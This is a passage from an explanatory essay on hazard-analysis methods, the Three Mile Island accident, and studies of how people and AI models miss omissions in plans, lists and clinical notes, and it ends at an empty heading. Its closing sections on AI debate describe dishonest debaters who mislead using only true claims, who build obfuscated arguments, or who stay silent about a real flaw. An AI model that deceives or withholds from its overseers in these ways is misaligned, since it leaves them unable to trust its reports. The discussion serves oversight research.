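| Late | An order arrives after the export | Nobody moves the orders of a woman admitted at two on Saturday morning |
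| Reverse | Orders have to go back to the old system | The plan has no way back if the new system fails |
| Other than | The file holds wrong information | The import could swap two patients' doses |

The word "late" leads the team to the missing case if they apply it to individual orders. A team that considered only the whole export finishing late could fill in the row and still miss that case.

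Nothing in the table leads to the drug cabinets, because the nightly restocking list is a separate flow that the plan doesn't mention. The team would do better to diagram everything that leaves the old system. The restocking list would then be one of the lines, and applying "no" to it would reveal the problem immediately, but somebody has to know about the list to include it in the diagram.

The guide words don't expose the wrong framing either, because they only produce departures from the intended result. This team's intended result is that all the records reach the new system, and a nurse who can't log in doesn't change that. If the team had written that every patient should get every dose, the guide word "no" would have led directly to the missed insulin.

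STPA would probably handle the framing better, since the team has to write down unacceptable losses before it looks at any step. In a hospital, "a patient misses a dose" would be an obvious entry. The team would also apply four prompts to the command to switch off the old system, and "too early" could lead them to the woman's orders. Finding the problem with the cabinets would still depend on whether the pharmacy's nightly list appeared on the diagram.

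### How much the lists agree

If these methods produced complete lists, two competent teams studying the same process should write nearly the same list. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues had two teams from two teaching hospitals in the same English hospital trust carry out separate FMEAs on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that need careful monitoring.

The teams divided the process into similar steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each missed 33 that the other had found.

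Shebl and colleagues then compared the results with three years of reports in the trust's incident database. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most common type of report, and neither team had listed omitted doses at all. (The last two involved a doctor prescribing the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection.)

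Both teams' maps included the step of giving the drug, so a missing step can't explain this omission. A HAZOP team applying the guide word "no" to that step would have had to write "the nurse doesn't give the dose". Fixed guide words might therefore help where asking "How could this step fail?" relies too much on the team's memory, although the study didn't test them.

We can't use 13 out of 22 to measure how complete the lists were, because the sample is small and hospital staff report few of the things that go wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6 percent of the harmful events that a review of patient records found. They also asked 56 other staff to comment on the analyses. Three consultants replied, and one named further gaps, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight.

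Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two methods in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), at a service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked on the same day with the same facilitators. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA, while the other spent two hours on the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), answering questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?"

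The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the FMEA group found 72, with limited overlap. The FMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. Of those 12, five had a partial match on the SWIFT list and seven had no match.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't respond. One of the researchers applied each method. The table shows their results beside those of the two hospital studies. For the warfarin service, it includes only full matches, and the two counts differ because one entry could match two on the other list.

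| Comparison | First list | Second list | Entries with a match | Share of each list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two FMEA teams, antibiotics | 50 | 50 | 17 | 34% and 34% |
| SWIFT and FMEA, warfarin service | 61 | 72 | 17 and 16 | 28% and 22% |
| FMEA and STPA, collision avoidance | 21 | 22 | 13 | 62% and 59% |

Agreement is highest for the car, perhaps because both analysts worked from the same detailed description of a fairly simple system. But with one analyst per method, we can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person. The warfarin study has the same problem, since the two groups differed in their members and hours as well as their methods. The antibiotic teams used the same method and still disagreed, so differences in method can't fully explain the disagreements.

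Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgment. When Potts and another researcher independently compared the two warfarin lists, they agreed only moderately at first and had to add a category for partial matches.

Sulaman and colleagues found little difference in the types of hazard that STPA and FMEA uncovered. Both found software faults, contrary to claims in earlier work on STPA that traditional methods such as FMEA couldn't. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's results favour STPA more. They had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. STPA led to a greater number of distinct software safety requirements than FMEA or fault trees, but it took longer. As with premortems, a longer list doesn't show how much was still missing.

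A second team is well worth having. Adding the second antibiotic team's list to the first raised the number of failures identified from 50 to 83, assuming that all of them were real. When two lists differ, at least one is incomplete, unless the extra entries are false alarms. Both lists can also miss the same failure, as the antibiotic teams' lists did with omitted doses, so agreement between lists doesn't show that they are complete. On certain assumptions, statisticians can use the overlap to estimate how many failures both lists missed.

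### A full table for an incomplete model

The two warfarin groups worked from the same task diagram, which covered only what the service directly controlled. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics took blood samples.

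The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The group "parked" the subject because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, so it never reached the final list. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change.

Automation can make this kind of gap harder to see. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses an AI model to carry out STPA. For every control action, the tool creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe command. The model must fill every slot with a concrete danger or explain why that type doesn't apply, so this part of the analysis is complete by construction. But the model writes the losses, the hazards and the control diagram freely, and anything it leaves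 out there gets no slot.

Suppose the hospital's diagram has 30 control actions, with four slots for each. A reviewer can easily confirm that all 120 slots are full. But if the diagram omits a thirty-first action, the old system's restocking instructions to the pharmacy, the reviewer will still count 120 out of 120. The Rust compiler's check on coins had the same limit, since it could not detect a coin missing from the list.

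People also make these choices when they do the analysis by hand. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed a company that lets an AI agent it doesn't fully trust work on secret code. The analysis covers the agent's use but not the earlier design and testing of the safeguards, and it concentrates on one of six losses and one of 18 hazards. These limits are sensible for a demonstration. But if the company had tested its safeguards badly, that mistake would have no control action of its own in the analysis, however carefully Mylius completed the rest.

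### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was a far larger attempt to list the ways in which a system could fail. It estimated the probability and consequences of major accidents at American nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, led the work. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate and add up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. The proposal persuaded but troubled Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, who wondered whether they dared to attempt it.

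The analysts combined fault trees with event trees, which work forward from an initial mishap and branch according to whether each safety system works.

Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 100 years and that two backup pumps each fail one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently of each other, the yearly probability that the pipe breaks and both pumps fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that once in 10,000 years, a fire causes a leak and also disables both pumps. This is 100 times as likely as the accident on the tree. If nobody thinks of the fire, though, it adds nothing to the total. In the experiments on cars that wouldn't start, people barely noticed when whole branches of a fault tree were missing.

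Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). They considered its basic method sound and wanted the NRC to use the method more, but thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They held that it was "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing such trees, and that the important thing was to be able to show, with reasonable assurance, that the trees left out only small contributions to the risk.

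The reviewers disagreed about whether the study had met that standard. They defined a significant omission as one that would at least double the overall risk, and nobody had demonstrated one in the three years since the study appeared. They also thought that if the study had missed a major type of accident, early signs of it might have begun to appear by then, because reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years in total. They saw none, except possibly the fire at Browns Ferry, but acknowledged that people might have failed to recognise such signs.

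Some of the reviewers concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the estimated risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that peer review before publication had been inadequate. On March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

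The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened, as it was meant to. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators took a light in the control room to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument led them to believe that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted.

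The Reactor Safety Study had considered this general kind of accident and concluded that small leaks of coolant, disturbances in normal operation and human errors all contributed substantially to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for giving these too little priority. An earlier incident justified the review group's doubt about unrecognised warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, though without damaging the core.

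It was harder to foresee why the operators would turn down cooling that was working. They did so deliberately because they misunderstood the state of the reactor. An event tree that records only whether the emergency cooling starts has no branch for operators later turning it down. STPA's prompt about stopping a command too soon fits this case well, but it is easy to choose the right prompt after an accident.

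The accident also casts some doubt on the study's numbers. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, which implies only about a 2.5 percent chance of at least one core melt in 500 reactor-years. A single accident can't show how wrong the estimate was, or how much of the error came from omissions. The study had examined two reactors in detail, neither of them at Three Mile Island, and applied the results to 98 others.

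### Borrowing failures from earlier designs

These prompts can be applied only to things that someone has put in the model. In the early 1990s, Helm and Fickas's *Scare Tactics* proposed a way around this for Critter, a program that helped designers divide a large task among people and machines. A planning program would search for sequences of actions that defeated the design's goals. But it could use only the actions that the designer had described, so if the designer of a library system never entered "steal book", the planner would never warn about theft.

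Helm and Fickas proposed storing typical failures alongside each way of dividing up a task. One such way is to pass responsibility from one person or machine to another, and a typical failure is that the second doesn't detect the handover. In their example, an elevator stays where it is because it doesn't detect that a passenger has stepped in. The designer's original model didn't cover detecting passengers, and the stored failure adds it. The designer can then provide a button for the passenger to press and a light to confirm that it worked.

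The hospital's plan also involves a handover, from the old record system to the new one, and the record of the woman admitted at two o'clock is lost between them. Another stored failure might be that a system's owners switch it off while something else still depends on it. That would prompt the team to ask who else uses the old system, even if none of them had heard of the restocking list.

This approach relies on someone having already seen a similar failure and described it in a form that fits the new design. Helm and Fickas illustrated it by reproducing steps from another researcher's published elevator design. They didn't measure how many unknown failures it could find, and they acknowledged that a very general scenario might save the planner no work compared with searching the design directly.

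People can find failures in existing documents without special software. Shebl and colleagues suggest that FMEA teams consult audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. Both antibiotic teams would have found the omitted doses in the trust's database. Our hospital's project team could start with the hour-by-hour sheet that the American hospital group used for its own switch. That sheet has a separate line for the drug cabinets.

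## How well AI systems notice what is missing

An AI system could read the other hospital group's sheet, along with thousands of pages of incident reports, before the project team first met. It could then write its own plan or review the team's. Researchers have recently tested AI models on both tasks, and the models usually handled what was in the text better than what was missing from it.

### What AI-written plans leave out

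*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, a task from military planning. Before proposing any action, a military staff reads its orders, the intelligence reports and the legal guidance to work out what the problem is. It identifies the tasks it must carry out, the limits it must respect, and what the commander still needs to know. The test used ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were deliberately incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. The models could write up to 3,000 words for each brief.

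Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for briefs on the ten crises. In one crisis, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba, and the staff must also prepare plans for regime change that nobody has yet approved. One requirement is that the brief point out the tension between these two tasks. Other requirements are to avoid a particular mistake, such as treating a moderately confident judgment about who carried out an attack as a confirmed fact. An AI judge graded the briefs using the experts' list, without seeing the documents.

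The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the requirements right. Across all the models, results were worse when the answer was harder to find in the documents:

| Where the answer was | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several documents | 49% |
| Not stated, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

In a brief on the Cuban crisis, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence of killings in another, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. It had the facts it needed to make that inference but didn't connect them. The hospital team made the same kind of mistake when it overlooked the woman admitted at two.

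The models also did better at describing the situation than at anticipating decisions. They met 72 percent of the requirements about limits on the operation, but only 31 percent of those about what the commander needed to know before deciding. A hospital plan with the same weakness might give the time of the switch-off without saying what the director should check before approving it.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then sorted the judge's explanations for 31,882 unmet requirements by keyword. They classed 60.2 percent as outright omissions, 8.2 percent as incomplete treatment and 1.6 percent as incorrect or unsupported content. Another 28 percent fitted none of their categories, so the real shares could be quite different.

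The contrast between 60 percent and less than 2 percent also makes the briefs look more accurate than they were. Those figures cover only requirements to include something, which a brief usually fails by leaving the thing out. Other requirements named a mistake to avoid, and the models made that mistake a little over a quarter of the time, or about four times per brief.

The word limit may have caused some of the omissions. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 and GPT-5.4's by 0.123, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. A model that thought of a point but cut it to save words would get the same score as one that never thought of it.

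We also can't say whether 62 percent is worse than a competent staff would manage, because there are no human-written briefs to compare. A planning team needs a week or more to write one, so the researchers used their experts' time to write requirements instead.

The experts may have left things out too. If none of them had considered a real danger, a brief's score was the same whether or not it raised that danger. The scores therefore measure only how much of the experts' list the models covered.

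### Spotting a gap with the original alongside

Finding an omission should be easiest for a reviewer who has a complete copy to compare. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, each with a second version missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked which lines had been removed. An ordinary file-comparison program can find them almost instantly. The highest average F1 score was 71.2 percent, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 95.4 percent on the number sequences but only 30.9 percent on the code.

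Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5 percent on the poems and at least 86.2 percent on the code. Their scores for finding omissions were 56.9 percent lower on average. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, which stands out in an old poem even if you have never read the original poem.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each piece of text to other pieces. In their account, a deleted line leaves nothing at that spot for attention to pick out. When the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. This fits their explanation, but a marker also shows where the gap is, which would help any reviewer, human or AI.

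These scores describe models from the first half of 2025, not current ones. The benchmark still shows that a model can fail to report a missing line even when it is given the original text containing that line. To do the task reliably, the model has to go through the original and look for each line in the shortened version.

### Reviewers that add too much

Most reviewers don't have a complete copy. Chen and colleagues proved that a reviewer can't certify a list as complete without outside information. They also measured how well AI reviewers repair faulty lists. They used WordNet, a large dictionary database, to get 240 lists of words that share a meaning. They added two wrong words to some lists and deleted two right ones from others. If the meaning was "of great size", for example, they might add "tiny" or delete "huge". They also tested the intact lists to see how often the reviewers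 would change a list that needed no changes.

The reviewers were three models of different sizes from the open Qwen2.5 family. Their sizes are measured in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Size of reviewer | Wrong words caught | Deleted words restored | Words added to each intact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

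The smaller reviewers rarely restored the missing words, even though they suggested about one addition for every intact list. The largest reviewer restored more of them, but it also added a great many other words. Some of those additions may have been good, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms and the researchers counted any word outside it as wrong.

To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with lists that anyone could check exactly. They gave the reviewer (GPT-5.1) 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfied the rule. It could find any omission by checking each word against the rule, without having to imagine what might be missing.

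GPT-5.1 caught 94 percent of the wrong entries and restored 64 percent of the missing ones. But it also proposed deletions for 64 percent of the correct lists and additions for 54 percent of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a score of 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones. The 95 percent interval for the missing-entry score runs from about −1 to 20, so the researchers could not tell whether GPT-5.1 was detecting omissions or just tended to add words.

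Subtracting false alarms may be too harsh. GPT-5.1 got credit for finding an omission only if it named a word the researchers had deleted, but any addition to a correct list seems to have counted as a false alarm. A reviewer that added words at random would often miss the deleted one, so the adjusted score probably understates how well GPT-5.1 did by restoring 64 percent.

False alarms also matter more when they are harder to check. Anyone can see in a second whether "balloon" contains a double letter, so a reviewer that restores most of the missing words and suggests a few wrong ones would be quite useful. But a hospital that received 500 possible failures from an AI reviewer would need to investigate each one, and it might not reach the message about the drug cabinets until number 340.

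Having the model check its own suggestions didn't work well in another of the researchers' experiments. They asked each Qwen model for a list ten times, pooled the answers, and had the same model judge every entry. Before checking, the pooled answers contained at most 55 percent of the correct entries. After checking, no more than 17 percent of the entries the model kept were correct, and the final lists were no better overall than a single attempt.

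The researchers didn't test reviewers who knew how many entries were missing or had a checklist of categories to consider. Either could help considerably, and the researchers acknowledge that this might shrink the difference between wrong and missing entries.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. An AI judge may then compare the note with a transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests whether these judges notice when a note leaves something out.

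The researchers first needed complete notes. They could not rely on clinicians' notes, because their AI-assisted audit of 98 found at least one significant discrepancy with the transcript in every note. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note until it contained them, and then removed one fact. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. They ended up with 298 pairs of notes in which one version lacked a fact and 202 in which one version contained an added or altered fact.

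The researchers then tried eight simple judges. Some checked only whether the note was accurate, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score out of ten. The researchers asked each judge either once or eight times.

The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note worse than the intact version, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed at random would score 0.50. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when facts had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when facts had been omitted.

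A clinic has only one version of each note, so its judge has to decide whether to flag the note without a second version to compare it with. Asking judges to look for missing information made them more likely to flag any note, whether or not it was intact. The yes-or-no judges given this instruction flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions, but also 32 percent of the intact ones. Among the judges that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3 percent of notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of intact notes, which is little better than chance.

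These results depend partly on the model. The eight judges all used the same OpenAI model with its reasoning turned off. A Gemini model given one of the scoring prompts flagged 19.9 percent of notes with omissions and only 2.1 percent of intact ones. It was still much better at ranking pairs with altered facts (0.96) than pairs with omissions (0.68). Some of the Gemini model's advantage may have come from reasoning, which couldn't be turned fully off.

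People may not share this weakness. The paper cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the planted errors. The comparison with the AI judges is rough, because the judges had a transcript and the physicians had no source document. The result doesn't conflict with the fault-tree experiments, because those didn't test how well people notice false entries.

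### Listing the facts, then looking for each one

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing in particular to look for. "Does this note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" does, and a judge can answer it by reading the note. Enumerate-then-check replaces the open question with many closed ones. The version in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* has four stages:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically important facts. It found about 39 per consultation.
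2. Another model removes facts that the transcript doesn't support or that repeat others. It also grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. A further check goes over the facts marked absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The method flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions, 39.7 percent of the notes missing a critical fact, and 2.7 percent of the intact notes. It also named the missing fact, so a doctor would have something specific to check and not just a warning.

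The way the last stage combines the verdicts affects how many omissions are caught. The researchers tried averaging the verdicts into a single score for how much of the list each note covered. Intact notes averaged 95.3 percent and notes with an omission averaged 92.9 percent, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes an average. In a smaller held-out set of notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent of the omissions, while averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

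A program for improving prompts found a similar method on its own by repeatedly rewriting a judge's instructions and keeping the versions that did better. In the best version, the judge had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It did this and scored the note out of ten in a single response. Once the researchers allowed the judge to reason at length, they could treat any score below ten as a sign of an omission. In a majority vote over three runs, the judge flagged 36.9 percent of notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of intact ones.

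Suppose that a clinic has 1,000 notes and 200 of them have an omission like those in the experiment. If these rates held, the clinic would see roughly the following:

| Method | Omissions found | Omissions missed | False alarms | What an alarm contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple judge that gives scores | 17 | 183 | 52 | A score |
| Separate list and checks | 49 | 151 | 22 | The missing fact and its severity |
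| List and checks in one response | 74 | 126 | 50 | A score |

Both new methods are clear improvements, but they still miss most of the omissions. The separate checks cost about $0.45 per note, while the single response cost about $0.05.

To find out why listing helped, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the finished list of facts but still asked it for one overall score. Its ability to rank pairs with omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A system that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79, so most of the improvement came from judging the facts separately rather than from having the list. A hospital that gives its reviewers a good list of risks but asks only for a general opinion of the plan may lose much of the list's value.

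The method looks only for expected facts, so it misses invented ones. When the system scored notes by how much of the list they covered, it correctly ranked only 66% of pairs with added or altered facts, compared with 94% for the best simple judge. A clinic would need to check for both omissions and added or altered facts.

Both methods also nearly always failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. If a doctor's examination finding is missing from the examination section but still mentioned in the conclusions, the checker finds it there and doesn't flag the omission. Of 57 such notes, the separate checks flagged none and the single response flagged four. A careful reader could still recover the information in many of these cases, so they are probably the least harmful omissions in the set.

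The researchers also ran a harder test, applying the methods to 261 real notes from three commercial products. An earlier review had confirmed omissions in 87 of these notes. The separate checks flagged 51.7 percent of those 87, but also 22.4 percent of the notes that the review had cleared. The single-response judge flagged 85.1 percent of the notes with confirmed omissions and 44.2 percent of the cleared notes. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review missed. With a stricter threshold, the single-response judge flagged 32.2 percent of the notes with confirmed omissions and 5.2 percent of the cleared notes.

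The researchers work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems. One of the judges they tested comes from the company's product, and they designed the system of separate checks that they recommend. They report that a physician reviewed ten of the 35 notes on which that system and the best simple judge disagreed, and agreed with the system on all ten. The physician didn't know which system had given which verdict, but was the paper's lead author. The company has released its prompts and test notes, so others can repeat the main experiment, and an independent repetition would be stronger evidence than the ten cases.

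### Where more reasoning helped

Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them time to consider what else could matter. More reasoning reduced omissions a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

The table shows results from Chen and colleagues and from the experiments on clinical notes. The first three rows are F1 scores. The other rows show how often the judge gave a note with an omission a worse mark than the matching note without one.

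| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 lists the words that satisfy a stated rule | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 writes tests for a computer program | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.1 writes tests for a computer program | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| A simple judge reviews clinical notes | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| A judge with hand-written instructions for finding omissions reviews the notes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
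| A judge told to list the facts and check each one reviews the notes | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The largest gain came when GPT-5.1 had all the words in front of it and a rule it could apply to each. With room to reason, it could go through the words one at a time instead of trying to produce the whole list at once. Even a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, raised its score from 0.26 to 0.999 by writing a short program to apply the rule instead of listing the words itself.

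Writing tests for a computer program is different because nobody supplies a rule for what the tests should contain, so the model has to work out from a description what a correct program would do. Reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.1 appeared to do worse with reasoning, but that could be chance. These results are only indirect evidence about omissions, since most of the failures came from tests that expected the wrong answer, not from missing tests.

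On the clinical notes, reasoning helped the judge told to list the facts first the most. Listing and checking dozens of facts takes space, and without reasoning the judge had to fit its whole answer into about a page and a half. The simple judge gained almost as much without being told to list facts, while the judge with detailed instructions about omissions gained almost nothing. I don't see a simple explanation for this pattern. Reasoning also made the judges better at spotting added and altered facts, so it didn't close the gap between those errors and omissions.

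In the military planning test, more reasoning made no consistent difference. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of five models from low to high, which increased the amount of reasoning at least tenfold. No model's score changed by more than 0.08, and some fell. In the older test with poems and code, Fu and colleagues found that reasoning raised scores by 7.9 percent on average for the two models they tested with and without it. The models often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, though.

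These results may mean that reasoning helps most when the model has a definite set of things to work through. A planner anticipating what a commander will need to know has no such set, and thinking longer may mostly produce more about points already considered. The results fit this interpretation only loosely, and none of the experiments tested it directly.

### Plans have no transcript

Listing the important facts and then checking clinical notes for each one worked because everything a note should have recorded was somewhere in the transcript of the conversation. This didn't guarantee that every omission would be caught, since a model had to decide which facts in the transcript were important.

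The hospital does have something like a transcript for its medication orders, namely the list of orders active in the old system when it is switched off. A program can compare that list with the new system and report any missing orders, including those of the woman admitted at two.

The restocking list may even be on record. If the old system logs every document it prints, an AI system could go through a month of entries and look for the step of the plan that replaces each one. The nightly list would appear about thirty times. This turns a search for unknown dependencies into a series of small checks, which current models can do fairly well. Somebody still has to think of looking at the print log, and the log won't show a power cut, a nurse who can't log in, or a department that reads its information from the old system's screen and never prints anything.

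Someone has to come up with the list for dangers of that kind. The military planning test shows how much easier the work is once a list exists. When the AI judge had the experts' requirements, it agreed with the majority of a panel of four planners on 78 percent of the verdicts the panel could settle. The planners often disagreed, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The models that wrote the briefs had the documents but not the requirements, and they met only a third of the requirements that called for an inference.

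An AI system that writes both a plan and a list of what could go wrong will probably leave many of the same things out of both. If it lists a third of the serious dangers and checks each one without error, it can find at most a third of the serious omissions. A reader who sees a long list with a verdict beside every entry might still trust the plan more than before.

Consulting a different model or a person with different experience could add entries, as could using the guide words that safety engineers use. Developers can also train a model specifically to name what a plan omits, and reward it when someone confirms the omission is real.

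## Reviewers rewarded for naming what is missing

In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise summaries, and the critiques pointed out missing information as well as inaccuracies. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than they did unaided. In 2024 OpenAI asked contractors to put subtle bugs into AI-written code and used the results to train critics.

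Somebody still has to decide whether a criticism is right. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system answers the critic and a human judge picks the winner. Developers would train both systems on the judge's verdicts. Each system gains by naming what its opponent left out, so the judge only has to recognise an omission, which is usually much easier than thinking of it.

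### One round on the hospital's plan

Suppose an AI system proposes the hospital's plan, and its opponent objects that no step transfers the orders of a woman admitted at 2 a.m. on Saturday. The judge can check this objection against the times of the export and the switch-off, and against the emergency department's opening hours.

The proposer might answer that the comparison in step 2 would catch her missing orders. The opponent could then point out that neither set of records in that comparison includes her. Each exchange narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it.

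This works only if the rules let the opponent object to something the plan doesn't say. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes human debates in which the honest side had to pick one of the other side's claims to attack. A dishonest debater could mislead while making only true claims. The solution was to ask in every round which answer is better, given everything both sides have claimed. The opponent can then attack the step from the claims to the conclusion. The expert who wrote rebuttals in Ought's film experiment could have benefited from such a rule.

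### What the opponent's silence tells the judge

When the opponent raises no objection, the judge should be reassured only if the opponent would have found any serious flaw. Rohin Shah and the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued about this assumption in the comments on Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an option is terrible by your own values, there is some way to explain to you why. Demski calls such an explanation a "defeater". The case of the woman admitted at two is a defeater for the hospital's plan. Demski also assumes that bad objections have defeaters, since otherwise a clever critic could talk the judge out of almost anything.

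Shah pointed out that the argument also needs debaters who can find a defeater whenever one exists. With such debaters, a judge could conclude from the opponent's silence that there is no good objection. But Armstrong's hypothesis is only that somebody could explain the flaw, which doesn't mean a debater would find it. The project team missed the problem with the drug cabinets even though it takes one sentence to explain.

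Even an opponent who has found a flaw needs a reason to mention it. Under Demski's scoring, a debater gets 1 point for an objection that convinces the judge and loses 2 if the other side then convinces the judge that it was wrong. If the chance of a successful rebuttal is *r*, a convincing objection is worth on average

1 − 2*r*.

Conceding is worth 0, so objecting is the better choice only when *r* is below one half. This discourages false objections if they are easy to rebut. But if the proposer can talk the judge out of a true objection 60 percent of the time, objecting is worth −0.2, and the opponent does better by keeping quiet about a real omission.

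Shah raised this problem, and Demski conceded that the post hadn't made much of a case for the scoring rule. Shah also argued that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty if every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply, because nothing in the game would then distinguish true arguments from false ones. Demski agreed that a judge would be helpless in that situation, but hoped a weaker assumption would be enough, namely that convincing false replies are harder to find during training.

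### When nobody has thought of the omission

If neither AI system knows where the restocking list comes from, the opponent will concede and the judge will approve the plan. Debate isn't really meant for this case. Barnes and Christiano want a model to tell us what consequences it expects from a plan it recommends, and they focus on harm from misalignment rather than incompetence. If the proposer knew that the cabinets would run low and kept quiet, an equally well-informed opponent could expose the omission.

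Rewards might still help when neither system has identified the omission. Training changes the critic itself, unlike the payments that failed to help college students think of more actions. After thousands of plans, a critic might learn to check what else uses a system before anyone switches it off. It would learn this only if somebody had confirmed omissions of that kind during training. It would also need permission to look beyond the plan, for instance at the old system's print log.

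### Knowing that something is wrong but not where

An opponent can also have good reason to think a plan is flawed without being able to name the flaw. In debates about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, whose fatal error is very hard to locate.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, picks a number *X*, and argues that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number does have factors, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But a debater who could always tell which one was false could factor RSA-2048, and nobody is known to have done that. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can split each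 range again.

The dishonest argument is a coverage claim, and a factor would disprove it. The hospital's proposer could argue in the same way that nothing else depends on the old system, by dividing the departments into two groups and claiming that neither group does. An opponent familiar with twenty earlier switches might be almost certain that something will break but not know in which group. An opponent who was bluffing about a sound plan would tell the judge much the same thing.

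Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. Debaters built them by choosing a subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50 percent likely if it was wrong, then arguing from it and repeating this. Honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano laid out two, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written down.

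A hospital with 40 departments can call them all. For larger problems, writing everything out may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a short computation by an AI system can become far too long when written in a form that people could judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

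### Prover-estimator debate

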